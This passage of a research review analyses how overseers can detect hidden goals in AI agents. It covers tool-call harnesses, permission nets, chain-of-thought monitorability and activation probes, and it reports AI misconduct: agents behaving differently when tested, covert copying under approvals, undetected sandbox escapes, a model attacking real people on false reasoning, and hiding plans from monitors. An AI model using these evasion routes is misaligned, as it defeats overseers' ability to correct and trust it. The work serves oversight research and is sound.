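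If 3,000 clean tests suggest a copying rate below 0.1%, the overseer can then conclude that the rate on real jobs is below 10.1%. With more realistic tests, on which the agent's best guess about whether it was being tested was right only 50.5% of the time, the limit would be 1.1%. It is hard to establish how well the agent could guess, because an agent that recognises tests may not show it.

For many purposes, the overseer doesn't need to identify the goal. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to infer which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Other rewards would also have explained those trips, but the differences may not matter for people travelling on much the same roads.

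An overseer can also keep watching after the tests end. If the overseer reads Log B for every job, an agent gains nothing by recognising tests, because any copy it makes will appear in the log. However, the overseer will see the copy only after the agent has made it.

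## Applying the formalisms to language-model agents

Log B has a separate entry for copying. A real agent built on a language model may instead have one tool that runs any command the agent types, and the log shows the same kind of entry whether the command moves a file, copies it or emails it. Checking such an agent for diagnosability or opacity first requires deciding what its states and events are and what the overseer sees. Several researchers made similar choices in 2026 to block unsafe actions, and their models are a useful starting point.

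### A session as a sequence of tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines an agent's session as a transition system, which is another term for a discrete-event system. A fixed function π serves as the observation map, though the paper doesn't use that term. π turns the session's history into the trace that the monitor, ContrAgent, checks. The trace has one entry for each action, and the entry for a tool call includes the call's result.

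A tool call can contain any text, so the number of possible events is infinite. ContrAgent obtains a finite automaton by reducing each event to the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. Ten tests allow at most 1,024 kinds of event. The automaton treats two calls with the same answers as identical, so the choice of tests determines which runs are observation-equivalent.

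ContrAgent's rules are contracts written in temporal logic. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee, such as approval before any refund, that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. ContrAgent can block the first call that would make a contract impossible to satisfy, or it can check a recorded session. On four benchmarks, it was competitive with methods that use a language model as the judge, and it checked each call orders of magnitude faster.

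### Approvals that run out

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) models the agent's permissions with a Petri net. A Petri net has places that hold marks, and an action can happen only by using up enough marks from the right places. Here the marks represent approvals, capabilities and units of budget. If a user gives the tidying agent two approvals to copy files, each copy uses one, and the harness blocks a third request however the agent words it.

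| | ContrAgent | Petri-net harness |
|---|---|---|
| State | events so far, remembered facts, counters | the marks in each place |
| Events | tool calls, tool results, the model's inputs and outputs | tool calls, tool results, human decisions |
| What the checker uses | answers to a fixed list of tests | the marks, plus a check on each call's arguments |
| What it guarantees | the agent's trace breaks no contract | no run reaches a forbidden state |

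The harness can block a tool call but not a tool's result or a person's decision, so it has to block any call after which events outside its control could lead to a forbidden state. Gu and Zhu analyzed this constraint for an agent that releases software and found that the release is safe only if the harness can still block some step after the rollout has started. Otherwise, the new version could go live after an incident had frozen all releases. Splitting the rollout into two phases gives the harness a step it can block.

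In the model, the guarantee holds for every sequence of calls the agent might propose. It also holds for the running system under four assumptions, which together require that the net tracks the system accurately and that nothing bypasses the harness.

An agent that meets a refusal can try again, and each attempt requires another call to the language model. Gu and Zhu therefore also look for the harness that interferes least with the agent, using an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. In one example, the agent makes premature release requests only after the tests have finished. Running the security scan before the tests is then worthwhile if the chance of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72%. The estimate covers which actions the agent proposes, regardless of its reasons, and the harness stays safe even if the estimate is wrong.

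### Permitted actions and hidden goals

Both systems specify which sequences of actions an agent may carry out, but not its reasons for acting. Suppose the user approves one backup, and a covert agent uses the approval to make a copy for its own purposes. This satisfies every rule, because the agent had approval before it made the copy and used that approval only once. Gu and Zhu also point out that their harness would miss a secret carried in the arguments of a permitted call.

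Task Shield, an earlier system that Xiao and colleagues discuss, comes closer to examining goals because it checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal. But it doesn't infer the agent's goal. The tidying agent's covert goal includes the permitted one, so most of its calls would pass this check.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies a gate that must decide before each irreversible action whether to allow it, and must never interfere with a compliant agent. Such a gate can enforce only rules whose violations show up at a definite point in the run. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation could always still arrive. It is even less able to enforce "the agent has no covert goal", because an honest agent and a patient covert one can take exactly the same actions.

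A harness can still produce evidence about goals. Gu and Zhu's harness logs every proposal, so a refused request for an unauthorised copy would stay on record. An overseer could treat that request like the permission request in Log D, although the agent's request may come from an instruction that somebody planted in a file.

An agent may keep trying after its actions are refused. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one in which 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions were blocked. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, but such persistence would at least give an overseer more entries to learn from.

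### Opacity for language models

Yin's 2026 overview ends with a short list of future directions, one of which is using opacity to study privacy in language models. Prompts, conversation records and training data can contain sensitive information, which a model may repeat or allow someone to infer. Yin asks whether opacity could provide a checkable definition of confidentiality for such systems, and whether methods such as supervisory control could reduce leaks. Researchers would still have to develop a suitable model of the system, a model of the attacker and a measurable goal.

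In that proposal, the secret is a person's data and the observer is an intruder. Yin doesn't consider the case where the secret is an agent's goal and the observer is its overseer. Gu and Zhu use supervisory control, which comes from the same field as diagnosability, and Xiao and colleagues use monitors from runtime verification, but both check whether the agent's actions follow the rules rather than whether its intent can be inferred.

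### Obstacles to building the model

An overseer would have to learn a language model's transitions from logs, because nobody can write them down as the Michigan engineers could for a stuck valve. ProbGuard, which both groups compare with their own work, does something like this by fitting a probabilistic model to an agent's behaviour and stepping in when the estimated risk gets too high. A model learned from logs is a poor guide to behaviour that the logs don't contain. It can also go out of date as soon as someone acts on it. Ray shows that when blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, logs from an unblocked agent may not reveal how a blocked one will behave. Yin lists opacity analysis from data alone as an open problem.

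The number of states is a second difficulty. A language model's next action can depend on all the text in its context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^500,000 possible texts of 100,000 tokens, and the estimator works with sets of states, of which there can be even more. Any usable automaton therefore has to treat huge numbers of different situations as the same. The Petri-net harness avoids much of the problem by modelling only the permissions, not the language model, although the net can still grow exponentially when the marks carry data.

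The meaning of an action also depends on its content. Ray gives the example of an assistant that must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, exceed a daily limit on payments to any recipient, or send anything after the user withdraws access. An automaton with counters can check the limit and the withdrawal exactly. Checking for personal information requires a judgement about the text, which will sometimes be wrong. If a classifier decides which commands count as copying and misses some, Log B becomes similar to Log E, in which some copies stay hidden.

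Ray proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a rule is trivial when the rule has two counters that can both increase and decrease. The question is decidable in polynomial memory for a restricted class of rules that covers spending limits and withdrawn access.

Candidate goals are even harder to write down. The planning methods need each goal in a formal language. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the standard planning language had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very uncertain. Better translation would help only with goals that someone had thought to describe, and a language-model agent can pick up new goals from anything it reads.

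### Verdicts that survive an approximate model

The automaton will be wrong somewhere, and the direction of the error matters. Suppose it includes every run the real agent can carry out, plus some it can't, and its observation map is correct. If this model is diagnosable, the real system is too, with the same delay. A real system that was not diagnosable would have pairs of runs, one with the copy and one without, that leave the same log however long the overseer waits. The model would contain those pairs too, so it would also fail the test.

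If a model contains only real runs but omits some, passing a test on it proves little, but failing is conclusive because the ambiguous runs in the model really exist.

| Verdict from the model | Model has every real run and some extra ones | Model has only real runs but lacks some |
|---|---|---|
| a forbidden sequence never happens | reliable | may be wrong |
| diagnosable | reliable | may be wrong |
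| not diagnosable | may be wrong | reliable |
| opaque | may be wrong | may be wrong |
| not opaque | may be wrong | may be wrong |

Opacity is hard to establish with an inexact model because it requires a cover for every secret run. The model may include secret runs or covers that the real agent doesn't have, or omit ones that it does. To prove that the agent is opaque, an analyst would need a model that includes all of its secret runs, possibly with some extra, but only honest runs that it can actually produce. To prove that it isn't opaque, the model would need to include all of its honest runs, possibly with some extra, but only real secret runs. With probabilities, neither overestimating nor underestimating is safe, since a small error in the assumed behaviour of honest agents can eventually lead to false accusations.

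A harness can force the agent to fit the formal model. If nothing bypasses the harness, the sequences it permits include everything the agent can do with its tools, whatever the language model is like inside. An engineer could test the harness's automaton for diagnosability, and a pass would apply to the real agent if the automaton correctly represented what each call does, including any copying hidden inside a permitted command. Gu and Zhu don't use their net this way.

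An automaton built only from the harness's rules can't be used to infer an agent's goals. The harness permits the same sequences whatever the agent wants, so an honest agent and a covert one have the same possible runs in the automaton, and the overseer can't tell them apart from any log. To detect a goal, the overseer has to know something about how agents with different goals behave differently, which the harness's rules don't specify.

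### Reasoning text as extra log entries

A log of tool calls leaves out most of what a language model writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, proposed reading models' written reasoning for "the intent to misbehave", and warned that this opportunity might be fragile. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three types of monitorability, including one that concerns why a model did something, which is closest to intent, and one that concerns what steps it took.

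Adding the reasoning to the log refines the observation map. Runs that looked different still do, and some that looked the same now look different, so an ideal overseer can infer at least as much as before. Suppose the covert tidying agent always writes that it will keep a copy before it makes one, and an honest agent never writes this. Like the permission request in Log D, that sentence gives the overseer advance warning, without adding a step to the task.

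The warning depends on the agent having to write its plan down and being unable to write something else instead. An agent that plans the copy silently, or leaves it out of its written reasoning, produces the same log as an honest agent, so the overseer again has only Log A. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains, which are close to these two abilities.

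They also found that models do more without written reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. This is a problem for developers because the first stage of training aims for better prediction.

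Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) supports their caution. Across 12 models, the relationship between controlling the reasoning and being hard to monitor varied with the kinds of control and monitoring.

### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of new models, including one that measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Planning to copy some files takes much less thought than solving even the six-minute problems.

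In another test, models were told to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test measured what models can do when instructed, but it suggests that logs of actions alone are becoming less informative about capable agents.

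AISI also found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. How much this weakens behavioural tests depends on how often the model suspects this on real jobs. The model may consider the possibility without acting on it, although AISI found that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

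### Reading the reasoning correctly

An agent produces its own reasoning text, so an overseer can't treat that text as a direct record of the agent's state. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An overseer who took the reasoning at face value would have concluded that the model believed it was harming nobody.

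*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm. Even if the model's reasoning is honest, the monitor can miss the harm because it is weak or cooperates with the model it is watching.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning, but this method involves no such training. It is less clear whether the method would work on an agent that had a covert goal and a reason to keep that goal out of its written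 reasoning.

### Reading the model's internal activations

An overseer with access to the model can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Arghal and colleagues tested how much this adds to observing behaviour alone. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which had to find its way across grids to a goal square.

When the agent needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may associate keys with progress because of games in its training data.

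A probe, a small separate network, was trained to infer from the agent's activations what the agent took each square of the grid to contain. The probe was right about 75% of the time before the agent reasoned and 60% afterwards. It found the rough positions of the agent and the goal but not the details of the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the grid the probe recovered. Many of the agent's errors may therefore have come from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a different goal. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the agent's moves as a whole fitted the real grid slightly better (87%) than the recovered one (83%).

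Another decoder, meant to recover the agent's plan, predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 42% before it and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. At best, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model further by cutting off its reasoning at many points and making it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text stated a choice at an identifiable point, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. An overseer who can run the model this way could therefore learn its next move well before one who only reads the reasoning.

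An agent may not use the information that can be decoded from its activations. Okcu and colleagues could redirect the agent by giving it reasoning from a different decision, but editing the activations they had decoded had much less effect. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning on the agent's moves and activations to estimate what it valued, but the result predicted only 45% of new moves. Even in a small grid with a known task, an overseer who could read the agent's beliefs and estimate its values would often have mispredicted its next move.

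Developers have begun to use such readings on much larger models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. Without one, an overseer can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse on a real job.
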